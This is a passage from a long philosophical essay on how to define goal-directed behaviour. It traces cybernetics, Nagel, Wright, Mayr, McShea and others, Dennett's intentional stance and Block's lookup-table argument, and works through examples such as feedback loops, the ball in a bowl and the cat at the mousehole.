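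A short note in the same journal, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1951), complained that the whole discussion had overlooked psychology. That is hardly fair to Taylor, who had ended up defining purpose in terms of belief and desire. Later philosophers long continued to discuss another of Taylor's worries, about what happens when there is no goal object to send out signals.

### Jonas on having a purpose

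The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas attacked cybernetics on different grounds in 1953. He argued that a servomechanism, a machine that controls itself by feedback, carries out a purpose without having one. The torpedo's purpose belongs to the people who built and fired it. Jonas allowed that such a machine has something like a sense organ guiding something like a limb, but he argued that it has no needs. An animal must keep taking in food and air to stay alive, so it has a stake in how its actions turn out. A machine that is switched off continues to exist, undamaged.

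Jonas was in effect offering the unique quality that Rosenblueth and colleagues said nobody had found. They already had a partial answer, because in discussing the clock they had distinguished what a machine is *for* from what its performance heads towards. The two can even conflict. A homing torpedo might lose the enemy, pick up the noise of the submarine that fired it, and turn round. It would still be homing, although it would no longer be carrying out anybody's purpose. The direction of its behaviour is therefore not simply its designers' purpose carried out indirectly.

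However, this does not give the torpedo a stake in the outcome, which is what Jonas meant by having a purpose. His condition seems to mark a real difference between torpedoes and animals, but it is a further question whether it separates behaviour that has a goal from behaviour that does not. Huxley's frog, with its cerebral hemispheres removed, needed food as much as any frog but starved because it did not feed itself, so need does not by itself produce pursuit. Nor is need required, since the torpedo pursues its target without needing anything. As *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) recounts, Jonas thought the reality of teleology rests on phenomenology, the study of experience as we live through it, rather than on scientific explanation. Someone who accepts this will not expect to establish from the outside whether another creature has purposes, except by analogy with themselves.

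### A loop and a filter

Taylor and Jonas both thought that the 1943 definition left out something about the agent. The definition also has an internal problem. Rosenblueth and colleagues had set structure aside, and they closed their paper by insisting that teleology concerns behaviour and not functional relationships. But feedback seems to be a fact about structure, since it requires a path by which the results of an action return and alter the action. They even used physiology to decide which behaviour involves feedback. They denied that the snake's strike does because it is over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. A strictly behavioural test would have been to move the frog in mid-strike and observe where the snake's head went.

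A small calculation shows how much an observer can learn from outside. Two boxes each have a dial that sets a command *r* and a needle that shows an output *y*.

The first box contains a loop. It subtracts the output from the command and multiplies the difference by 9, which engineers call a forward gain of 9. The result is the output, together with any disturbance *d* that someone adds to it from outside. So *y* = 9(*r* − *y*) + *d*, and solving for *y* gives

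*y* = 0.9*r* + 0.1*d*.

The second box contains a plain filter, which multiplies the command by 0.9 and never registers what the output is doing. Any disturbance simply adds on, so

*y* = 0.9*r* + *d*.

With both dials set to 10, both outputs settle at 9. In the loop, this is because the difference between the dial and the output is then 1, and 9 times 1 is 9. Without a disturbance, the two needles agree at every dial setting, so an observer could not tell the boxes apart from any number of readings. The speed of the needles would not help either, since an engineer can give the filter the same lag as the loop.

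A downward push of 5 on both outputs drops the filter's needle from 9 to 4. In the loop, the fall widens the difference between command and output to 1.5. The loop multiplies this difference by nine to give 13.5, and subtracting the push of 5 leaves an output of 8.5. This is a fall of only 0.5, so the loop has cancelled nine-tenths of the push.

| Command set to 10 | Output of the loop | Output of the filter |
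|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 9 | 9 |
| Disturbance of −5 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Disturbance of +5 | 9.5 | 14 |
| No disturbance, internal gain halved | about 8.2 | 4.5 |

So both sides of the 1943 paper have some merit. An observer can tell these two boxes apart without opening them, as a behaviourist would hope, but only by seeing them disturbed and knowing what the disturbance was. A record of inputs and outputs without a disturbance, however long, is not enough to distinguish them. Identifying Perry's compensatory adjustment also required a known disturbance. The frog experimenters had already been supplying disturbances by amputating a foot or upturning a jar.

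Even testing with a disturbance does not prove that there is a loop. The filter could be given a gauge that measures the push directly and subtracts nine-tenths of it. The output would then be 0.9*r* + *d* − 0.9*d*, which is the loop's formula, without any feedback from the output. The two boxes will behave differently if a push arrives by a route the gauge does not cover, so an observer who has tried only one kind of push cannot assume that another would give the same result.

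The last row of the table shows a different kind of test, in which the change is made inside the box. Halving the gain reduces the loop's output by less than a tenth and the filter's by half. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, used the same effect. He wanted amplifiers for undersea telephone cables that would work for perhaps twenty years on the ocean floor, although their vacuum tubes weakened with age. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, his solution in 1927 was to build in far more amplification than he needed and use negative feedback to give up most of it. Weakening tubes then made almost no difference to the signal. Someone who saw only a steady output over twenty years would have to know that the tubes had aged before drawing any conclusion from it.

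It is also unclear what the loop's goal is. Its output stays near 9 when disturbed, so an observer would probably say the goal is 9. But the box compares its output with 10, which it never reaches unless a disturbance happens to push it there. Raising the forward gain to 99 would bring the output to 9.9 and make the discrepancy too small to matter, but a loop this simple always has some. Watt's governor has the same discrepancy, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load. The 1943 definition refers to "the final state interpreted as the purpose" but does not specify which state that is when a system stays near one state and measures its error from another.

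Taylor, Israel Scheffler and other critics had attacked the word "teleological" and the treatment of organisms and machines as black boxes, known only by their inputs and outputs. But Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, noticed that both factions largely took the central idea, feedback, for granted, on more or less intuitive grounds. The exchange of 1950 supports his point. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined feedback by the margin of error from a goal. Taylor thought he was expressing the same idea when he said that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing, but his version does not mention a goal.

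The two versions classify some ordinary things differently. A car with its accelerator fixed in one position gains speed until air resistance balances the engine. If a gust slows it down, the resistance falls and the car returns to its old speed. The car is active, because it burns its own fuel, and the effects of its motion act back to oppose the motion. By Taylor's wording this is negative feedback, although nothing in the car compares its speed with a target. A car with cruise control does make that comparison, and an observer will see the difference on a hill, where the first car slows down and stays slow while the second opens its throttle. But this is a difference in how much of the hill's effect each car cancels, and nobody in the 1943 paper or the 1950 exchange had said how much a machine must cancel to count as purposeful.

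## Definitions of goal-directedness and their counterexamples, 1950 to now

From 1950 onwards, philosophers and biologists tried to define what separates a system that has a goal from one that merely settles into a stable state. They wanted a definition that covered falcons, kidneys and homing torpedoes without using words such as "strive" or "seek". Most started from plasticity and persistence, the features that had made the headless frog's behaviour look purposive. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines both in purely causal terms, plasticity as reaching one outcome by different routes and persistence as compensating for disturbances along the way.

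A ball in a bowl has both features. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside, and if someone knocks it away, it comes back. Hardly anybody thinks the ball is trying to get there, so each definition has to either exclude it or come with a reason for including it.

### Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) defined a relation that he called directive correlation. For example, when a gun aims itself at an aircraft by radar, the aircraft's present course, *C*, affects both where the aircraft will be in a few seconds, *E*, and where the gun points, *R*. The result, *G*, is that the shell hits the aircraft. *R* and *E* are directively correlated with respect to *G* if every course within some range produces an *R* and an *E* that together bring about *G*, but the *R* produced by one course would miss if combined with the *E* produced by another.

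Sommerhoff also required *R* and *E* to be independent, meaning that the laws of nature alone would allow any value of one to occur with any value of the other. A gun can point in any direction, wherever the aircraft is. The ball fails this test because its distance from the bottom of the bowl fixes the force pulling it back, so the two cannot be correlated in Sommerhoff's sense. When a ball of mass *m* is a small distance *x* from the bottom of a bowl that curves with radius *r*, gravity pulls it back along the slope with a force of about *mgx*/*r*, where *g* is the strength of gravity.

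Sommerhoff later used the example of a rat to show why psychologists cannot avoid goals. Von Glasersfeld (1990) recounts it in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*. A rat has learned its way through a maze to a food box. If the experimenter floods the maze, the rat swims to the box, using quite different movements. Sommerhoff concluded that to list an animal's responses is "to list the goals rather than the movements". Skinner's way of counting lever presses fits this remark well.

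The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite offered a simpler definition in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). A system's initial state and its surroundings, which he called field conditions, together determine a chain of causes and effects. He defined the variancy as the collection of all sets of field conditions under which the chain ends in the goal, and called behaviour plastic if its variancy has more than one member. A falcon that catches pigeons in calm air, in wind and over trees has a wide variancy. Someone who knows this from experience can predict that the falcon will catch a pigeon without knowing the weather or anything about its nerves. This explains why it is useful to talk of goals, but the ball also has a wide variancy, and Braithwaite's definition does not exclude it.

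In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the American philosopher Ernest Nagel defined goal-directedness by how a system's parts compensate for changes in one another. Suppose a system's state depends on three variables, *A*, *B* and *C*, and some combinations of their values put it in state *G*. The system is "directively organized" if, for a range of changes in *A* that would by themselves take it out of *G*, *B* or *C* changes in a way that keeps or restores *G*. Bedau illustrates this in *Goal-directed systems and the good* with the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change in a way that restores the concentration.

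Nagel wanted to show that goals give biology no special kind of explanation. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012) reports Nagel's argument that biologists' talk of functions differs only in emphasis from ordinary physical explanation and needs no logic of its own. A wide definition of goal-directedness helps that argument, but Nagel conceded that a definition based only on plasticity and persistence was too wide. It would cover nearly every process that returns to equilibrium, and the word "goal-directed" would then distinguish nothing.

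### Does independence exclude the ball?

In his Dewey Lectures of 1977, Nagel relied on the requirement that the variables be independent, much as Sommerhoff had, but did not make clear which variables he meant. Bedau tries five readings and finds a problem with each.

| What must be independent | What this excludes | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| At least two variables that govern the system | The ball in the bowl and an ideal pendulum | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because its length varies with the temperature |
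| At least two forces that restore the goal state | The rubber-band pendulum | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back |
| At least two restoring forces, which must also be coordinated | The magnetic pendulum | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
| The deflecting forces from the restoring forces | All these pendulums | Most systems with real goals fail, because they work by matching one to the other |
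| The same, apart from any match that the system itself brings about | Systems in which the laws of nature alone produce the match | The ball in the bowl passes |

Nagel adopted the last reading after criticism from the British philosopher Andrew Woodfield, using Watt's governor as his example. If the governor is disconnected, the engine can run at any speed while the arms hang at any angle. Speed and angle match only because of how the machine is assembled. Bedau replies that the same is true of the bowl, because if it shatters, the ball no longer rolls back when pushed.

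Bedau's counterexample seems to stand, although a defender of Nagel could say that the arms and the engine both survive the disconnection, whereas a shattered bowl no longer exerts any restoring force that could vary by itself. The slope of the clay seems close enough to the engineer's linkage, because it too could have been different. A potter could have made the clay flat at a given point or turned it downwards, and the ball rolls back only because he made the sides rise.

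The demand also makes goals depend on what scientists count as a law. Nagel accepted that if the link between the governor and the engine's speed were a law of nature, the engine would no longer be goal-directed. He had pointed out in 1961 that people once thought falling stones and rising smoke were heading for their natural places, and that physicists later reclassified both. According to Suppes, Nagel did not mind this dependence. It is still strange, because a change in the accepted laws would change which machines have goals without changing how any of them runs.

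Rosenblueth and colleagues would have ruled out the ball as passive, but that test does not rule out the car with a fixed accelerator, which burns fuel and still returns to its old speed. Bedau rejects the view that the ball does have a goal and that goals are everywhere, because a broken thermostat would then have as its goal whatever temperature it settled at, and nobody could call it broken. He also rejects the view that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. He argues that undiscovered animals have goals nobody has thought about, and that caring where the ball goes does not give it a goal. He concludes that no value-free description can define goal-directedness.

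### The cat at the mousehole

In 1959 the American philosopher Israel Scheffler argued that these definitions, which wrongly include the ball, also exclude behaviour that is goal-directed. His example was a cat crouching in front of a mousehole with no mouse inside. If behaviour is goal-directed only when signals from the goal guide it, the cat has no goal, since an absent mouse sends no signals. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, mention Scheffler's more extreme examples of people searching for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, which could never have sent anyone a signal.

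A supporter of feedback can answer that the cat is responding to a smell that mice have left behind. This explains why the cat chose that hole, but not why its goal is a mouse rather than the smell. It also doesn't explain how someone can search for the philosopher's stone, which doesn't exist and so can't leave a smell.

Braithwaite's definition does not require signals, but it does require success. An observer discovers the variancy by watching similar systems reach the goal in various conditions, so he cannot discover it if they never reach the goal. Scheffler considered dropping the requirement that the goal be reached and found that this led to a second difficulty, multiple goals. If the cat need not catch anything, its crouching fits the goal of catching a bird as well as the goal of catching a mouse.

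The obvious repair is to ask what the cat *would* do. If a mouse came out, the cat would chase and catch it, so the mouse is its goal. Woodfield suggested a version of this on Braithwaite's behalf, and Tugby thinks it is the best chance for anyone who wants to define goals by behaviour. He then gives examples in which it goes wrong:

- As the mouse appears, the owner offers the cat some salmon, and the cat loses interest in the mouse. It was waiting for a mouse, but it would not have caught one.
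- A bird of prey regularly misses its aim and only wounds its victims. It would do so in nearly every trial, although it is trying to kill. This example comes from the philosopher Douglas Ehring.
- If somebody put a bowl of cream nearby, the cat would go and drink it. It was not waiting for cream. This one is Scheffler's own.

We can deal with the salmon by requiring the cat's inner state to stay the same during the test, or by requiring only that the cat catch the mouse in a suitable proportion of cases. Neither change helps with the bird, because its inner state is constant and it typically fails. Woodfield's version adds that there must be no obstacles. But nobody could list every obstacle, and if an obstacle is whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition means only that the cat will catch the mouse unless something stops it.

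The cream is less of a problem than Scheffler thought. We can ask what the cat's crouching depends on instead of what else the cat would pursue. If the cat moves when somebody moves the smell of mice to another hole, but not when somebody moves the cream, then the crouching has to do with mice. The wounding bird is a harder case. If it attacks again whenever its victim is still alive, we have some reason to think it aims to kill. But if it always flies off after one strike, nothing in its behaviour supports Ehring's claim that killing is its goal, and he has to rely on something else.

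Tugby notices that philosophers met the same three kinds of counterexample when they tried to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what a thing would do if struck. Some of them abandoned such definitions and treated dispositions as real "powers" that are directed at a result whether or not it ever happens. He suggests that having a goal may be a plastic and persistent power of this kind. The cat's power would then be directed at mice even if it never sees one. This explains what the cat's goal consists in, but not how anyone could discover it, since two cats with different powers might crouch in the same way. Tugby admits that it is unclear whether there can be a power to do something impossible, so the philosopher's stone remains a difficulty.

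### Adding a law, a history or a mechanism

Other philosophers decided that present behaviour was not enough and added something to it. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who argued with Wiener) added a special kind of law. An animal acts for a goal if it does a thing whenever its situation makes that thing necessary for the goal. Suppose a wall separates a cat from its food. If the only gap is on the left, the cat must go left to reach the food, and if someone moves the gap to the right, it must go right. An observer can work out which way the cat must go before it moves, so Taylor denied that he was appealing to anything hidden.

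The British physiologist Denis Noble replied in 1967 that every such situation also has an ordinary description, such as the gap being on the left or on the right. If the situation is enough to make the cat go left when described as "going left is required", it is also enough when described by the position of the gap. A set of ordinary laws therefore covers the same cases as each law of Taylor's kind, and no observation of the cat could show that Taylor's law is more basic.

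Taylor answered that the ordinary descriptions might share only the fact that the action is required for the goal. We could then predict a new case from his law but not from a list of past cases. This is a good point about prediction, but it does not show that the list lacks a simple physical explanation. The torpedo's list has one, because a device that turns towards the louder side will produce every turn the torpedo needs. A law of Taylor's kind also holds for the ball, which rolls left whenever rolling left is required to reach the bottom. He can exclude the ball only because physicists have a more basic law for it, and he could not learn that from watching the ball.

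The American philosopher Larry Wright included the history of a behaviour in his definition. According to his *Teleological Explanations* (1976), a creature does *B* for the sake of *G* if *B* tends to bring about *G*, and *B* happens because it tends to do so. Perry had proposed much the same in 1917. This definition handles both the ball and the cat better than the earlier ones. The ball would roll just as readily down a slope that led off a cliff, so the fact that rolling leads to the bottom of a bowl does not explain why it rolls. Cats crouch at mouseholes because crouching there has tended to produce mice for them or their ancestors, so the cat's goal is mice, not cream, even if it catches nothing tonight.

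Suppes describes Nagel's criticism that Wright's related account of biological functions made natural selection too much like a conscious agent choosing between options. This criticism applies more to the comparison with conscious choice than to Wright's definition, because a trait can spread as a result of its effects without anybody choosing it. A more serious problem with the definition is that two animals could have identical behaviour and nervous systems, yet only one would have a goal because the other lacked the right past. Nagel and his allies thought that whether a system has a goal depends on its present characteristics, and that even a machine that came together by accident could have one. Wright's formula does not fit the alchemist either, since nothing he does tends to produce the philosopher's stone.

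Woodfield's *Teleology* (1976) added an internal state to the definition of goal-directedness. He took wanting as the central case of having a goal, and thought that other systems have goals so far as something in them plays a similar role. This easily explains the alchemist, who can have an idea of the stone although there is no stone. Tugby's objection to theories of this type is that simple goal-directed systems do not seem to represent anything. If we count the signal in a torpedo's steering as a representation of the ship, we face Richard Taylor's difficulty over belief again, because we must explain why that signal represents a ship while the ball's position does not represent the bottom of the bowl.

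The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr also defined goal-directedness by something inside the system, in his case a program. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) traces how he adopted the word "teleonomy", which Colin Pittendrigh had coined in 1958. In 1974 Mayr used it for any process or behaviour that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". In organisms this was chiefly the genetic program, which natural selection shapes and each cell decodes. He called processes that reach an end merely through natural laws "teleomatic", a category that includes the ball's movement.

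The distinction is doubtful. Mayr defined a program as information that leads a process towards a given end, so his definition assumes the notion it is supposed to explain. He also counted the weight in a loaded die as perhaps the simplest program. But the weight makes the die come to rest on one face much as the shape of the bowl makes the ball come to rest at the bottom, so if the weight is a program, it is hard to see why the shape isn't. Nagel objected that a program is not enough for a goal in any case. A program controls the knee-jerk reflex, but the reflex is not persistent, because it does not repeat if someone holds the leg down.

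### McShea's fields

In 2012 the American biologist Daniel McShea asked how goal-directed systems are built, rather than how to define them. He proposed that they all share a hierarchical structure, in which a smaller thing moves inside a larger "field" that directs it. For a bacterium swimming towards food, the field is the gradient of chemicals spreading from the food. For a person feeling for a light switch in the dark, it is the surface of the wall. The field's size explains both persistence and plasticity. Because the field extends well beyond the thing it directs, it can still guide a bacterium that a current has carried off course, and it can guide bacteria that start from different places.

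The theory can readily explain why a cat waits at an empty mousehole, since a field of mouse smell can hold the cat there after the mouse has gone. It is less clear what field directs a search for the Holy Grail. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) derives an account of agency from the same theory, based on hierarchy and control within the organism, and presumably the direction in such a search must come from there. But if the field is inside the searcher, an observer cannot map it as he can map a chemical gradient, and the account becomes closer to Woodfield's.

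The ball in its bowl seems to have the structure McShea describes, with the bowl as the field. Gunnar Babcock accepts this kind of consequence and has argued that goal-directedness exists throughout the non-living world. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, warn against forcing the subject into either-or choices. One can soften the conclusion about the ball by saying that it has a goal only to a small degree, but that requires a way to measure degrees of goal-directedness.

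Lee and McShea had already proposed one, with separate formulas for persistence and plasticity. Persistence is

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*),

where *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that go towards the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would do so by chance. On a line without boundaries, *R* is one half. A creature that always moves towards the goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. To measure plasticity, they plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance, fit a straight line, and divide 1 by its slope. A creature that goes straight there has a slope of 1 and so a plasticity of 1, while one that wanders has a steeper slope and a lower score.

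Lee and McShea tried this on *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel with a chemical attractant that was stronger at one end. Persistence was about 0.04 along most of the channel, which means about 52 of every 100 moves went the right way. Plasticity was 0.71. In 40 trials, a person also searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid. The person's persistence was mostly between 0.08 and 0.47, and higher once the finger was near enough to feel the warmth, but plasticity was only 0.18. Lee and McShea do not compare the person with the bacteria, because the tasks were so different. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components.

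The evidence for independence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The plasticity score for the bacteria includes only those that reached the goal during the recording. A bacterium that started far away could reach it in time only by taking a fairly direct route, which would make the slope too shallow and the score too high. Lee and McShea mention this selection but doubt that it biases the slope. Their thought experiment supports independence better. One person steadily zigzags towards a goal and gains very little with each step, while another mostly drifts but occasionally heads straight for it.

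In the experiment with bacteria, the attractant was a substance that *E. coli* cannot digest, so there was no food at the end of the channel. Lee and McShea chose an arbitrary line as the "goal", and when they recalculated with a line nearer the end with the most attractant, plasticity fell from 0.71 to 0.50. Their method therefore measures how well a creature approaches a goal that somebody has already named, so Scheffler's question about which goal it has must be answered first.

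A high score also does not show that a system has a goal. A ball rolling through syrup to the bottom of a bowl always moves in the right direction and takes the shortest path, so it scores 1 for both persistence and plasticity, far above the bacteria and the person. Lee and McShea can accept this, because they offer the measures only for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they set no minimum score for counting as one. But it means nobody can use these scores to say that the ball has a goal only to a small degree.

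### Mistakes and needs

Some recent writers have gone back to Bedau's view that the missing element is a standard by which behaviour can go well or badly. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, treat the possibility of making mistakes as essential to having a goal. This excludes the ball, which makes no mistake if it comes to rest on a chip in the bowl. The requirement also fits Ehring's bird, which makes a mistake each time it only wounds its prey. But we can call the wounding a mistake only if we already know that the bird is trying to kill, so we cannot identify the goal from mistakes alone.

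A creature's needs may provide an independent standard. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, derive such a standard from the way living systems maintain themselves, and treat a goal as a temporary state towards which an animal's sensing and moving converge. If the bird will starve unless it kills, its need for food is a reason to call wounding a failure, even if it never does more than wound. Nahas likewise holds that a goal must belong to an agent, and that an agent is something that pursues a way of life. He argues that the cybernetic and teleonomic accounts left out the agent, a complaint Jonas had made about the torpedo in 1953.

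Accounts of this kind give up the original aim of covering falcons and torpedoes with one definition. They also have trouble with people whose goals work against their survival, such as hunger strikers. Barandiaran and Rama may be able to answer this, because on their account what maintains itself includes an organised set of habits as well as a body, and a hunger strike might preserve the life someone has built while destroying the body. But an observer would have to know a great deal about the striker's life, beyond his refusal of food, to say whether the strike was for that life or for his body.

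## Whether the inner workings matter when behaviour is the same, 1971 to now

Woodfield held that a system with a goal must have something inside it that plays the part of a want. If two systems would behave alike in every circumstance, could one have a goal and the other lack it? The loop and the filter do not raise this question, because an observer can tell them apart by pushing on the output. With two systems that always behave alike, an observer could find a difference only by examining their inner workings.

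### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, gave the best-known argument that the inner workings don't matter when behaviour is the same. He imagined someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. From what Dennett called the physical stance, the player would work out the move from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but would take far too much work. From the design stance, the player would follow the program and assume that nothing breaks down, but Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this. The player's best hope is the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move given the machine's goals and information, and predicting that the machine will make it.

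The same method works on a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. We assume that it believes what it is in a position to see and wants what is good for it, so we expect it to go to the cheese. The basic rule is to attribute the beliefs and desires that the system *ought* to have, given its situation. Dennett admitted that this is circular, since we identify desires with the help of beliefs and beliefs with the help of desires. He thought three things constrain the attributions: what the creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

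In 1971 Dennett's view was close to Dewey's "real or unreal". He said that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it, and that a player can always refuse to use that strategy on a chess computer and "accept its checkmates". In *True Believers* (1981, reprinted in *The Intentional Stance*, 1987), he made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Two systems that would always behave alike are equally predictable, so on this view both have goals or neither does.

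### What the thermostat shows

Dennett applied the strategy to clams, apple trees and thermostats. He wrote that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe the room has reached the desired temperature". We can use this description to predict that the boiler will come on if someone opens a window. If someone holds an ice cube against the sensor, the boiler will heat a room that is already warm, as we would expect if the thermostat wanted 20 degrees and falsely believed the room was cold.

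But we can predict all of this by saying that the boiler is on when the sensor is below 20 degrees and off when it is above, and attributing beliefs and desires adds nothing to the prediction. Dennett also reports an electrician's remark that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. If the strategy works even on lightning, we learn little about something by finding that the strategy works on it. Dennett's requirement that the strategy predict a great deal of behaviour helps, but he gives no figure for how much is enough.

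Jonathan Bennett, who accepted most of Dennett's approach, proposed a unity condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). Under this condition, talk of goals adds something only if it brings together cases that no single mechanism covers. A thermostat fails because one mechanism accounts for everything it does. The restriction is sensible, but an observer needs to know about the mechanism to apply it. If two systems behaved alike, but one used a single mechanism and the other used many, Bennett's condition would treat them differently.

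### Compression and real patterns

Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that a description in terms of goals can be true of the world, even if the observer chooses to take the stance, because it can capture a regularity that a purely physical description spreads across countless details.

Dennett began with a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, except where random errors have changed some of them. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of exceptions often takes fewer. If nine dots are wrong, naming each position takes about 10 bits, so the list takes about 90 bits, and the rule adds only a little. If half the dots are wrong, no such description saves anything. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody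 has thought of that description.

The number of bits saved falls faster than his account suggests. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing their 225 positions would take more than 2,000 bits, far more than the picture itself. A better code, which uses the fact that three-quarters of the dots are right, needs about 730 bits. The pattern therefore still passes his test, though not by the method he describes.

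Dennett then turned to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either on or off. Each cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on, and otherwise it will be off. These rules determine everything that happens in the game, and nothing is hidden. Mathematicians have proved that some arrangement of cells would work as a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. Someone who recognised the chess player could predict the next configuration by thinking about good moves, while anyone else would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

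The plasticity of human behaviour is another example. In a passage from "True Believers" quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines a Martian who follows only the physical paths. The Martian would marvel that an Earthling's prediction came true after so many branches and detours. Dennett's test gives a reason to think that plasticity is a fact about the world, since a description in terms of beliefs and desires is shorter than a physical one.

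More than one description may still be correct. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who predict a woman's behaviour from different accounts of her beliefs and desires. Each treats his own failures as noise, and each is sometimes right where the other is wrong. Dennett thinks both patterns could be equally real, with no deeper fact to decide between them, even if they disagree about whether she will take her own life. He concedes that a closer look at the physical details just before she acted would favour one prediction, but replies that this means leaving the intentional stance and that one success does not make an account true. His reply is fair if the successes even out over time, but it also means he has decided in advance not to let internal evidence settle what she wants.

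### Block's table of conversations

In 1981 another American philosopher, Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that internal processing does matter, at least for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. His target was the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. The argument has five steps:

1. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour.
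2. A large team could therefore, in principle, list every such conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin that way, picks one at random and types the next line. It does the same after each new sentence, matching everything typed so far.
4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything.
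5. All it does is look things up, so it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

If all five steps are right, the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. Block claimed only that at least one way of producing the replies rules intelligence out. He allowed that Martians with very different psychological mechanisms could be as intelligent as we are.

He extended the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. An intelligent being's senses could register the world in coarse steps, like a series of newspaper pictures printed in dots. The being could then receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a lifetime, and programmers could in principle store a movement for each in a table. A robot with this table would act in every situation as a person does.

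The fifth step is the one a behaviourist would reject. Block supports it with the story of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The story shows that brilliant play is not always the player's own, but it does not show that looking up replies can never amount to thought. For that claim, Block relies on our judgement that such simple processing could not be intelligent. Most people probably share this judgement, but someone in Lewes's position could ask what justifies it when the behaviour is the same.

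### Replies to Block

The most obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block takes an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 sentences then allows (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possibilities, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because his opponents were defining intelligence. This is a good answer to a definition, which a single conceivable counterexample can refute. It does not refute the claim that sensible conversation is good evidence of intelligence, because no table of this size could be producing the conversation in our universe.

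Another objection is that the programmers have already done the thinking. When the machine makes a pun, one of them thought of it, so the conversation reveals the programmer's intelligence rather than the machine's. Block agrees, and says this is why the machine seems clever. But he adds in a note that the table could have come together by cosmic accident, in which case nobody would have thought of the pun. The objection therefore doesn't refute his claim, which is about what is possible. Like the objection about size, it explains why behaviour is normally good evidence, since such an accident is too unlikely to worry about.

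Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an explosive growth in the searching required. Block pointed out that this definition excludes the table by placing a condition on how the system produces its replies. Dennett told Block that he accepted the amended definition, so even the leading defender of the intentional stance did not define intelligence by behaviour alone.

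A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. This is plausible for a machine that only types, since people also use words when dealing with the things around them. It is harder to defend for Block's robot, which behaves like a person in every respect.

### From intelligence to goals

Block's argument does not automatically apply to goals. Two hypothetical robots look for a food dish in a set of rooms. One stores the dish's location and calculates a route there from its current position. The other has a table that lists, for every sequence of sensor readings it could receive, the move the first robot would make. Both robots go round obstacles and resume their course when someone moves them off it, and an observer taking the intentional stance can predict both equally well.

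It seems much less clear that a lookup table cannot have a goal than that it cannot think. A thermostat is in effect a table with two entries, so anyone who grants it a goal cannot deny one to the second robot just because that robot looks up its moves. Someone who follows Woodfield can deny the robot a goal because it has no single state that stands for the dish, but would have to argue separately that having a goal requires such a state.

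The robots do differ in how they respond to internal changes. If an engineer alters the stored location, the first robot goes to the new place from every starting point, taking new detours where necessary. Altering one entry in the second robot's table changes only the step it takes in one situation, so the engineer would have to rewrite the table entry by entry to send it somewhere else. Only the first robot, then, has a single internal cause of where all its behaviour leads. This is a reason to say that only the first is pursuing the dish, though it will not persuade anyone who thinks a goal is a feature of behaviour.

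### Every system is optimal for something

Dennett stated his view informally, so it was hard to say exactly which systems it covers. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) worked out a mathematical version in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They assume that an observer knows a system's whole policy, meaning the probability of each action after every possible history of inputs and actions, which is more than any real observer knows about behaviour.

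The observer then describes an imagined world that receives the system's actions and returns its inputs. In this world, an event called success may occur at any step, and the system may be unable to tell whether it has. The system's policy is optimal if no other policy is more likely to bring about success at least once. If it is optimal, the observer may treat the system as if it believed it was in this world and wanted success. The imagined world need not resemble the real one, because it represents what the system supposedly believes.

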